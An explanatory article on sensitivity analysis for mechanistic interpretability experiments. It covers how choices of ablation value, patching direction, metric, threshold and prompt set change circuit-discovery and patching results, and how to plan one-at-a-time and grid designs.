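# Sensitivity analysis of analyst choices in experiments on model internals

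## What experiments on model internals measure, and where the analyst has to choose

Sensitivity analysis means repeating an analysis under different settings to see whether its conclusion changes. In experiments on a neural network's internals, these settings include which layer to examine, how large an effect must be to count, and how many prompts to average over. A setting is an analyst choice if a competent researcher could reasonably have chosen it differently. A specification is one complete set of analyst choices, which yields one result. The specification behind a paper's main result is the paper's baseline.

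The experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain a model's behavior through its internal computations. Many of them are motivated by AI safety. If they can find where a model computes a refusal, for example, they may be able to monitor or change that computation, but a finding that holds at only one setting of the analyst's choices is a poor basis for doing so.

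### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to what is already there, so that after layer ℓ the vector is

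h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is a vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position, such as the residual stream or the output of a single head. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

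GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model on which interpretability researchers have tested many of their methods, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for 144 in total. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### The main kinds of experiment

In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the activations at one layer. High accuracy shows that the information is present in that layer. It does not show that the network uses the information, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A complex enough probe may also be computing the property on its own.

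Patching gives evidence about causes. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a chosen activation with one stored from a run on another input, and measures how much the output changes. Ablation removes a component's information by overwriting its activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists three common replacements: zero, the average over a dataset, and the value from a different input. The choice of replacement affects the results. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeros and used averages instead. The noise may arise because later parts of the network need the average value as a constant offset.

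Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs, to change its behaviour. A common way to get the vector is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The analyst then picks a layer, a token position and a steering strength, which is the size of the added vector. Analysts often choose these settings by searching. Barez and colleagues describe a search over layers and token positions for the vector that best turned a model's refusals on or off.

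Circuit discovery is the search for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task. One automated method, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It patches one connection at a time and deletes the connection if the task score changes by less than a threshold. A higher threshold deletes more connections, so the size of the circuit depends on the threshold the analyst chooses.

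### The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues introduced a task that much of the later literature reuses. The model has to continue an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong candidate is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

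Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Yet *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is roughly 80%. The scoring rule probably explains the gap. The 99.3% compares only the two names, while a stricter score requires the right name to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, and the right name's mean probability was just 49%.

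The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that a name has occurred before, S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from that name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads make that remaining name less likely. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average values lowered the logit difference by 0.46, leaving 87% of the full model's 3.56.

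### From prompt to published number

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used this known circuit to test how far patching results depend on the details of the method. Their basic experiment is simple enough to follow from start to finish. They ran GPT-2 small on a clean sentence and stored its activations. They ran it again on a corrupted sentence, in which the second "John" had become "Mary", so that the right answer was now "John". Then they ran the corrupted sentence once more with the output of one head replaced by its stored clean value. If the answer moves back towards "Mary", the head carries information that the task needs. The score is

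effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference between the clean sentence's answer and the other name. With invented round numbers, if LD is 3.6 on the clean run, −3.6 on the corrupted run and −1.8 after patching, the effect is 1.8 / 7.2 = 0.25, and the head restores a quarter of the lost performance. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, repeated the procedure for every head, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. The number that reaches the reader is a count of detected heads.

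At least nine analyst choices stand between the prompt and that count.

| Choice | In this experiment | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Sentences from the original templates | New templates, longer passages |
| Corruption | Second name swapped for the other | Random noise added to that name's vector |
| Direction | Clean activation into the corrupted run | Corrupted activation into the clean run |
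| Layer and component | One head at a time, all positions | Residual stream or MLP output, one position |
| Rank | The head's whole output vector | A subspace of a few dimensions |
| Metric | Normalised logit difference | Probability of the right name |
| Sample size | 500 prompts | 100 or 2,000 prompts |
| Threshold | Two standard deviations | Three, or a fixed effect size |
| Temperature | None, because the score uses logits | Any value above zero, if the score uses sampled text |

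Rank is the number of activation dimensions the analyst intervenes on. Temperature controls how random the model's text generation is, so it matters only in experiments that score generated answers. Even without temperature, two options for each of the other eight choices already give 2^8 = 256 specifications.

Zhang and Nanda tested some of the alternatives. With probability as the metric, the name swap and random noise each detected six of the 13 heads in the circuit's main classes, but not the same six. The swap found one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Noise found no Name Movers, two S-Inhibition Heads, and a Duplicate Token Head that the swap had missed. Under noise, head 0.10 also appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary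 text never produces, and so breaks the mechanism under study. They recommend the swap for that reason, though they call their evidence tentative.

Some corruptions also change which question the experiment answers. In the swap above, the right answer changes from the first name in the sentence to the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this kind of corruption traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object. Starting the sentence with "John and Mary" and having Mary give the drink changes the identity but not the position. Two researchers who choose different corruptions may therefore identify different heads and both be correct.

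The direction of patching can also affect which components an experiment finds. If either of two heads is enough for the task, putting a corrupted activation into one of them does little because the other still works, while restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer. The pattern reverses if the task needs both heads. As for the metric, Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most but advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

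### Selection without intent to mislead

Psychologists call this freedom "researcher degrees of freedom." The obvious way to abuse it is to try many analyses and publish the one that worked. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a less obvious problem, which they named "the garden of forking paths." A researcher can run a single analysis in good faith but still have chosen it based on the data.

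Suppose a researcher patches every head and gets unclear results. She looks at the prompts, notices that one template reads awkwardly, and drops it. The Name Mover Heads now stand out, and she writes up the result. She has a good reason for each step and runs only one test on the final data, but she would have kept the template if the first results had been clear. The error rate she reports is therefore wrong, because it holds only if she would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

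A short calculation gives the size of the problem when the settings tried are many. Say that no effect exists, and that an analyst tests 20 independent settings at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If there is no real effect and each setting is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five independent settings, 64% with 20, and over 99% with 100. Real settings are rarely independent. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, and two metrics computed on the same prompts usually move together, so the true figure for 20 settings tends to fall between 5% and 64%. Analysts can correct for the number of settings, but they have to know and disclose how many there were. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's standing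 problems, noting that papers often show selected examples, or tasks on which a method does well, and may leave out the failures.

### How far results have moved in other sciences

Researchers in other fields have measured the effect of analysis choices directly, in two ways. One is multiverse analysis, running and reporting all the defensible specifications instead of one. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, did this for a study that Cassee had co-written. The original study found that open-source projects discuss code changes less after they adopt continuous integration, which is software that automatically builds and tests each change. The reanalysis varied nine decisions and ran 3,072 specifications on the same data. Only six specifications, fewer than 0.2%, reproduced the published results. About a third failed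 to confirm at least one claim, another third contradicted one, and in the last third at least one statistical model could not fit the data. Changing only the length of the time periods altered the outcome in 86.3% of cases, and changing only the number of digits kept in rounding altered it in 2%.

The 0.2% reproduction rate is low partly because the criteria were strict. A specification counted as a reproduction only if the sign and significance of three parameters matched in each of four models, and a significant effect where the original had none counted as a contradiction. When the two measures of discussion were considered separately, around 20% of specifications matched. Excluding models that failed to fit, which nobody would publish, raises the 0.2% only to about 0.3%. Cassee and Feldt also chose a method known for giving analysts freedom and studied a single paper, so the rate can't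 be used to estimate how fragile software engineering findings are in general.

The other way is to give many analysts the same data and the same question. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) covers 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies, with at least five analysts for each study. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.2. Conclusions matched more often, with 74% of the reanalyses agreeing with the original, 24% finding no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% finding the opposite. Still, every analyst agreed with the original on only 34 of the 100 claims. The analysts had seen the published studies, which may have influenced some of them to use methods closer to the original, and the project left out studies whose results it could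 not first reproduce.

Much of the gap between 0.2% and 74% comes from what each project counted. Cassee and Feldt combined options mechanically and required a match on every parameter, whereas Aczel and colleagues collected the analyses that experts preferred and compared a single conclusion. Neither figure transfers to neural networks. Reanalyses agreed with the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often for experiments than for observational data, and patching is an experiment with unusually complete control, but interpretability has few settled conventions to narrow the options. A practical advantage of interpretability is that anyone with the model's weights can run the alternatives, as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) does by crossing seven choices behind claims about circuits.

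## Stating the claim and listing the choices that could change it

A sensitivity analysis begins with a written plan, which the analyst makes in this order:

1. Write the claim, with its direction, the quantity measured and its scope.
2. Name the baseline, including settings that seem too obvious to mention.
3. List every analyst choice, with its defensible values and a source for each value.
4. Separate the choices that change only the measurement from the choices that change the question.
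5. Fix the ranges before seeing results, and log any later change.

### Writing a claim that a result could contradict

The claim "Head 9.6 matters for indirect object identification" is too vague to test, because almost any effect would confirm it. A testable version is that putting head 9.6's clean output into a name-swapped run raises the normalised logit difference in GPT-2 small on sentences from the original 15 templates. A fall would count against this version, which covers no other model or type of sentence.

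Once the direction is fixed, the analyst can score every specification by the same rule. A result supports the claim if its confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, lies wholly on the claimed side of zero. If the claim is about a level, such as "the circuit recovers at least 80% of the logit difference", the analyst first subtracts that level from each score. A recovery of 87% with an interval from 84% to 90% becomes 7 percentage points with an interval from 4 to 10, which supports the claim.

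The quantity deserves the most care. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. In the paper's running example, if a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable at that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other components may be able to do the same job. Varying the probe's settings can't show this either, because every specification still measures decodability.

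Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some researchers use these verbs loosely, so some of the apparent overstatement reflects habits of wording.

A causal claim also rests on assumptions, which can help an analyst find choices to vary. For example, patching relies on the assumptions that the metric reflects the behaviour of interest and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. An analyst can check the first by trying another metric and the second by trying another replacement value. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the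 conclusion would change if it failed. They searched the main text of ten papers and found that none had a section for this, though six discussed some assumptions. They picked the ten by hand, and their larger audit of 30 papers relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, so neither sample gives a rate for the field.

A shared format would make claims easier to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that every lab express its claims as a set of nodes, edges, interventions and numerical outcomes, in files that software can use to recompute the scores.

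### Naming the baseline

Naming the baseline in advance stops the analyst from switching to whichever alternative gives the best-looking results, and giving a reason lets readers judge the choice. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, uses mean ablation as its baseline and zero ablation only as a check. The stated reason is that zeros are a harsher intervention and fit poorly with the paper's method for finding circuits, which measures activations relative to an average. That reason concerns the method, so it would hold whatever the results were.

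"Mean ablation" still leaves much of the baseline unspecified. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) divides an ablation into six choices.

| Part | What the analyst decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons |
| Component | What to overwrite | A node (a component's whole output), an edge (that output as one later component receives it), or a full path from input to output |
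| Value | What to put there instead | Zero, a mean, the value from another input ("resample"), noise |
| Token positions | Where in the text to do it | All positions, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Which run to start from | Remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | Which components to act on | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues described seven earlier circuit studies in these terms, and no two had used the same combination.

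What counts as a good score depends on both the direction of patching and the set of components patched. In a clean run, overwriting the circuit should destroy performance, while overwriting everything outside it should leave performance intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring back the right answer, while restoring everything else should not.

Two of these tests check whether the circuit alone can match the full model, but they differ in which paths the signal can take. One overwrites everything outside the circuit in a clean run, so the clean signal can travel only through the circuit. The other restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, so the restored signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

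### How far one circuit's score can move

Miller and colleagues then took the indirect object identification circuit as Wang and colleagues had published it and changed only the way of measuring it. The score was the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

recovery = 100 × LD circuit / LD full model.

The original 87% came from mean ablation of nodes and took into account the token positions where each head was supposed to act. Overwriting edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one, to above 100%, where it ranks the right name first by a wider margin than the whole model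 does. The combination of edges and specified positions matches the original hypothesis most closely, and its median score was well over 100%.

The circuit's score also depended on smaller details. It was higher on sentences that introduce the two names in one order than in the other, and it rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean values.

The arithmetic at the end can change the result even when every run is identical. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. One can equally compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Take two invented prompts:

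| | Full model's LD | Circuit's LD | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |

Averaging the logit differences first gives (3 + 1.5) / (4 + 1) = 90%. Computing each prompt's percentage first gives (75 + 150) / 2 = 112.5%. The second method gives prompt B as much weight as prompt A, although the full model only weakly prefers the right name on B. If a third prompt has a logit difference of 0.01 in the full model and 1 in the circuit, its recovery is 10,000%. Adding it raises the first method's result to about 110% and the second's to about 3,400%.

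On the real prompts, taking percentages first also gave substantially higher scores. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because of near-zero denominators like the one above. Even without those outliers, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

This shows that "87% faithful" describes the circuit and the measurement together, not that the circuit is wrong. Other work has found shifts of similar size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of testing circuits for a copying task. Keeping only the connections the search had selected gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points lower than keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components.

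But results do not always depend on such choices. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, and tests it on GPT-2 small with four replacement values: zero, mean, resampled and random noise. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four. The simpler approach of ablating one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. The same choice can therefore matter much more for one method than for another, so it is worth listing even when experience suggests that it is harmless.

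### When an alternative changes the question

Some disagreements between settings are not measurement errors. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program instead of learned, so its true algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only each token's position from that connection.

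Whether a connection that carries position information counts as part of the circuit can depend on the ablation method. Resample ablation replaces the connection's activation with one from the same position in another input. The replacement carries the same position information, so the output stays correct and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the position information, which breaks the computation and makes the connection look essential.

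The ACDC paper tested three search algorithms against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and they seemed to fall short. But all three relied on resampling or an approximation to it. Miller and colleagues later adapted two of them to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit that is correct under resampling. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

Both answers are correct because the two ablations test different things. Zero ablation tests what the model needs for the whole task, including working out positions, while resample ablation tests what it needs beyond whatever is the same for every input. The same distinction applies in a real language model. For indirect object identification, Miller and colleagues advise zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the analyst takes that as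 given.

One way to sort the list is to check whether opposite results from two values of a choice could both be true. If they could, the choice changes the question, and otherwise it changes only the measurement. Two random samples of 500 prompts from the same templates estimate the same average, so a disagreement between them is noise. Removing a signal tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring it tests whether the component is sufficient. These are different questions, since a head with a working backup can be sufficient without being necessary.

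Choices that change the question still belong in the plan, but under separate claims. The alternative is to narrow the original claim. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a training method that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, and it tests every circuit by resampling from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00, while a third scored 0.92. The paper therefore limits its claim to resampling ablation and does not assert that the circuits work when everything else is zero. Narrowing a claim is a legitimate way to handle sensitivity to a choice, provided the limit is stated wherever the claim is.

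### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain alternatives

Psychologists faced the same problem when multiverse analysis became popular. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) object to treating every available option as equally good. They sort decisions by what the analyst can expect before seeing results. Alternatives are equivalent if they should give practically the same answer, so the choice between them is arbitrary and all of them belong in one analysis. They are non-equivalent if there is good reason to prefer one or they estimate different things. If the analyst can't tell, the decision is uncertain, and the analyst should run and report the options separately as exploration.

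Del Giudice and Gangestad give three main reasons why alternatives may not be equivalent, and each has a counterpart in experiments on model internals:

- **Measurement.** One option captures the target less well. If the claim is about the choice between two names, overall accuracy is a worse measure than the logit difference, because unrelated words affect it too.
- **Effect.** The options estimate different quantities, as zero and resample ablation do in the compiled model.
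- **Precision.** One option is noisier. Twenty prompts and 500 prompts estimate the same average, but a null result from the 20 means much less.

Including clearly worse options alongside better ones can quickly distort the results, because the combinations multiply. If there are five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better in each choice, only one specification in 32 (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options each, it is one in 243 (0.4%). The median over all specifications then mostly reflects analyses that should not have been run, because they use at least one clearly worse option.

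Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this on simulated data for 300 people, in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They first mechanically combined 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, only 27% of the effects were statistically significant, and some of those had the wrong sign. A reader would have concluded that the effect was fragile or absent.

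They then kept only the options they could justify. They were still unsure whether to control for fatigue, so they ran six specifications without that control and six with it. Without it, all six effects were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, a little below 0.20 because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. With it, the effects lay between −0.04 and 0.01 and none was significant. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue, so controlling for fatigue hides the effect.

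Del Giudice and Gangestad constructed the data to make their point, so they knew the right answer. An analyst with real data would not know which set of six to believe, but she would know that the conclusion depended on a single decision about fatigue, which she could investigate. The median of the 1,216 mixed specifications did not show that dependence.

### Choosing the values

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis by researchers from several disciplines, gives the most recent general advice. It advises analysts to ask first whether an option is defensible, meaning that it could pass peer review as the only analysis in a paper. They then ask whether it is equivalent to the other defensible options, using a criterion stated in advance, such as whether the options measure the same effect.

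How strictly to apply the second question depends on the purpose. An analyst who wants to know whether one effect is robust should remove options that are not equivalent. An analyst investigating why published studies disagree may want to keep every defensible option, because the differences between them could explain the disagreement. Some researchers reject the word "equivalent" because any change in processing changes the data. Short and colleagues describe this dispute without settling it, and ask analysts to state their criterion and threshold either way.

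Each value on the list needs a source. Short and colleagues name literature reviews, expert panels, and independent analysts who each submit the one analysis they would prefer as possible sources. Interpretability researchers can also use published code, and *Explanation Multiplicity* took every value of its seven choices from an existing implementation. The sourcing can be brief. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites published work for mean ablation, resampling, noise and "optimal" ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model least. Its main experiments use zero ablation, which it calls arbitrary, so it repeats them with mean ablation.

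A combination of values can be indefensible or pointless even if each value is defensible on its own. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, two of the seven ablation methods never use the corrupted prompts, so varying the corruption under those methods would have produced duplicates. Leaving these out reduced the number of specifications from 23,520 to 18,480. Short and colleagues advise recording every excluded combination with the reason, so that readers can check whether the exclusions favour one result.

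For a numerical setting such as a threshold or steering strength, the range should cover at least the values used in published work on comparable models. Values outside that range are worth including if they show where the method stops working, but the analyst should label them as extreme, because the setting itself may guarantee the result or keep the model from working normally.

One option in an ordinary-looking list of choices can also force the outcome. Miller and colleagues retested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the rate of random guessing. With resampling it was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Readers can learn little about the circuit from the 0% score without knowing how the prompts were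 paired.

The analyst can set a minimum standard in advance for whether a model still works normally, for example that its accuracy on unrelated text stays within two points of its usual level. This standard should not be based on the effect under study. Short and colleagues warn against ranking analyses by effect size, because a biased method can produce a larger effect than a sound one.

Adding values that nobody would choose to the list makes an analysis look thorough but dilutes it, and can change any summary that counts how many specifications agree. A short list is acceptable. Del Giudice and Gangestad use sets of six and argue that a credible multiverse doesn't need dozens or hundreds of analyses.

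Part of a list might look like this for the claim that the indirect object circuit recovers at least 80% of the logit difference, given that a name comes next.

| Choice | Baseline | Alternative | Source | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Mean over prompts with unrelated names | Resample from the same prompts | Miller and colleagues | Same analysis; both keep what all the prompts share |
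| Value | As above | Zero | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Separate claim; it also removes the decision to output a name |
| Component | Nodes | Edges | Miller and colleagues | Not equivalent; edges fit better, because the circuit is a set of edges |
| Percentage | After averaging | Before averaging | Miller and colleagues | Separate; it weights all prompts equally and can explode |
| Prompts behind the mean | About seven per template | Larger samples | Miller and colleagues | Same question, but more precise; report the trend |

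The third row shows that writing the list can expose a problem with the baseline. If an alternative is clearly better, the analyst should change the baseline before running anything.

The plan then needs a date. *Explanation Multiplicity* committed its analysis plan to a public code repository before the main runs, with a draft abstract for each possible outcome. A separate file recorded every later deviation, when it happened, and whether the affected result was already known. Many interpretability projects start with weeks of informal exploration, so a plan written afterwards should also list the settings already tried. Otherwise the dated plan protects only against selecting settings for their results after that date.

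### The objection that the list is itself a choice

One valid but limited objection is that an analyst who can choose a convenient setting can also choose a convenient list. Short and colleagues concede that building a list always involves judgement, and that a narrow list can introduce bias while a broad one becomes hard to interpret. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each connection by how often it appears in circuits found under different settings. The same caveat applies to this method, because its scores would change with a different family of settings.

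Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that the analyst has to publish the reasons along with the list, and that readers can contest those reasons. A reader who thinks zero ablation belongs in the main analysis can point to the row that excludes it and dispute the reason given. A single unexplained setting would leave that reader much less to dispute. A reader who has the model's weights can also run the analysis with the excluded setting.

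Publishing the list is less effective at catching omissions that the whole field shares. *Explanation Multiplicity* drew its options from one software library, so it left out optimal ablation, which its author considers defensible but the library did not implement. Readers know about this gap because the paper reports it. If most researchers use the same few libraries, a list based on published practice will omit whatever those libraries omit, and critics who use them too may not notice.

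## Varying one choice at a time, and when to vary several together

After listing the choices, the analyst has to decide which combinations to run. One-at-a-time analysis covers every listed value in relatively few runs by changing a single choice from the baseline while keeping the others fixed. The full grid is the most thorough design because it runs every combination, but it can take more than a hundred times as many runs. Several useful designs lie between these two.

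### The one-at-a-time procedure

1. Run the baseline and record the effect with its confidence interval.
2. Switch one choice to an alternative value, leave everything else at the baseline, and record the new effect.
3. Subtract the baseline effect from the new one.
4. Repeat for the choice's other values, then return it to the baseline.
5. Do the same for every other choice on the list.
6. Report every change, including those near zero, and mark each specification that no longer supports the claim.

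If there are m choices and choice i has kᵢ values, the costs are

one-at-a-time runs = 1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1)

full-grid runs = Πkᵢ = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ.

With five choices of five values each, varying one choice at a time takes 1 + 5 × 4 = 21 runs, while testing every combination takes 5^5 = 3,125. At ten minutes a run, the 21 runs take three and a half hours and the 3,125 take about 22 days.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used a one-at-a-time design, though they don't call it that. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with methods that score each connection's importance. They compared four ways to estimate the scores, two ways to combine them over prompts and three kinds of replacement activation. A full grid would have taken 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 runs. They ran seven, six of which each differ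 from the seventh in only one choice.

One task was to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. The circuit's output differed from the full model's on 19% or 20% of prompts in six of the seven runs, and on 41% in the other. That run differed from the central run only in its replacement activations, so they must have caused the increase.

The main advantage of varying one choice at a time is that any change in the result must come from that choice. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, argue against one-at-a-time analysis of mathematical models, but they acknowledge this advantage and other reasons modellers like the method. Modellers trust their baseline and prefer to stay near it, and a program is less likely to crash when only one setting is unusual. A less respectable reason is that varying everything together may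 produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

The seven runs also show a limit of the design. Méloux and colleagues compared each circuit with a reference circuit by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On the year task, changing the replacement activations lowered the index from 1.000 to 0.571, and then taking the median of the scores instead of their sum lowered it to 0.086. No run combined the median with the original replacement activations, so it is unknown whether the median would have lowered the index as much on its own.

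### A reversal that no single change reveals

In this invented example, an analyst has two choices, A and B, each with a baseline value and one alternative. Varying one choice at a time takes three runs and leaves out the fourth, which uses both alternatives together and can be the one that matters.

| | B at baseline | B changed |
|---|---|---|
| **A at baseline** | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| **A changed** | +0.20 | −0.10 |

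Changing A alone lowers the effect by 0.10, and changing B alone lowers it by 0.15. Adding the two changes predicts 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.15 = +0.05 when both are made. The actual result is −0.10. The difference between the actual and predicted results is the interaction:

interaction = both − A alone − B alone + baseline = −0.10 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.30 = −0.15.

Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea (2008), in *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience for Geological Disposal*, give an equivalent definition, in which two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Here, changing A lowers the result by 0.10 when B is at its baseline and by 0.25 when B has changed.

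A one-at-a-time analysis runs three of the four cells and finds a positive effect in all of them. The analyst could truthfully report that the result held under every listed alternative, even though it fails when both choices change together.

An interaction is harder to estimate than a single effect because it combines four results. Suppose each result has an independent standard error of 0.03. The 95% interval for the −0.10 runs from about −0.16 to −0.04, which supports the reversal. The interaction has a standard error of √4 × 0.03 = 0.06 and an interval from about −0.27 to −0.03. Using the same prompts in all four cells usually narrows that interval, because the analyst can compute the interaction for each prompt and average the results, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts.

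If no choices interact, one-at-a-time analysis is enough. The effect under any combination is then the baseline effect plus the separate changes, so 21 runs are enough to predict all 3,125. An analyst can test this with one extra run that combines, for each choice, the alternative that lowered the effect most, and then compare the result with the prediction. In the example, this run reveals the reversal. A large gap between result and prediction proves that some choices interact. A close match is weaker evidence that none do, because interactions in opposite directions can cancel. The combined specification also has to be defensible in its own right.

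### How much of the space stays unexplored

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni made a geometric case against one-at-a-time analysis in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Treat each choice as a number scaled to run from −½ to ½, with the baseline at zero. Two choices then form a square, three form a cube, and more form a higher-dimensional cube. Moving one choice as far as it will go leads from the centre to the middle of a side, never to a corner. Every one-at-a-time point therefore lies inside the ball that just touches the sides, and that ball fills

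π^(m/2) / (2^m × Γ(m/2 + 1))

of the cube, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% for two choices, 52% for three, 16% for five and 0.25% for ten. Even these figures are generous, as Saltelli and colleagues point out, because the points don't fill the ball. They lie on a cross of straight lines through its centre.

The volume argument needs some adjustment for experiments on model internals. Many analyst choices are between categories, such as zero ablation and mean ablation, with no volume between them, so it works better to count combinations. With ten choices of two values each, a one-at-a-time analysis runs 11 of 1,024 combinations, or about 1%. If the choices don't interact, leaving the other combinations untested is harmless, because their results can be predicted from the 11 that were run.

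However, other researchers often use corners, which are specifications that differ from the baseline in many choices. The ablation settings of published circuit studies, for example, vary in this way.

### Grids for pairs that probably interact

Analysts can often guess which choices will interact. Layer and steering strength are likely to, because the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed size disturbs an early layer more than a late one. Threshold and metric are also likely to interact, because a cut-off of 0.1 is tiny for a logit difference but large for a probability.

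For a pair like this, the analyst runs every combination of the two choices and keeps the rest at the baseline. The one-at-a-time analysis already contains one row and one column of that grid, so the pair needs (kᵢ − 1)(kⱼ − 1) additional runs. For two choices with five values each, that is 16. Covering all ten pairs among five such choices takes 160 additional runs, for a total of 181 including the one-at-a-time runs, far below the 3,125 in the full grid. These pairwise grids can't reveal an interaction that appears only when three choices change together.

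Varying one choice at a time can miss an effect that appears only under certain settings of another choice. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, two of the ablation methods ignore the corrupted prompts, so with either as the baseline, varying the type of corruption alone would show no effect. Yet the interaction between ablation method and corruption type accounted for 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size, compared with 4.4% for ablation method alone.

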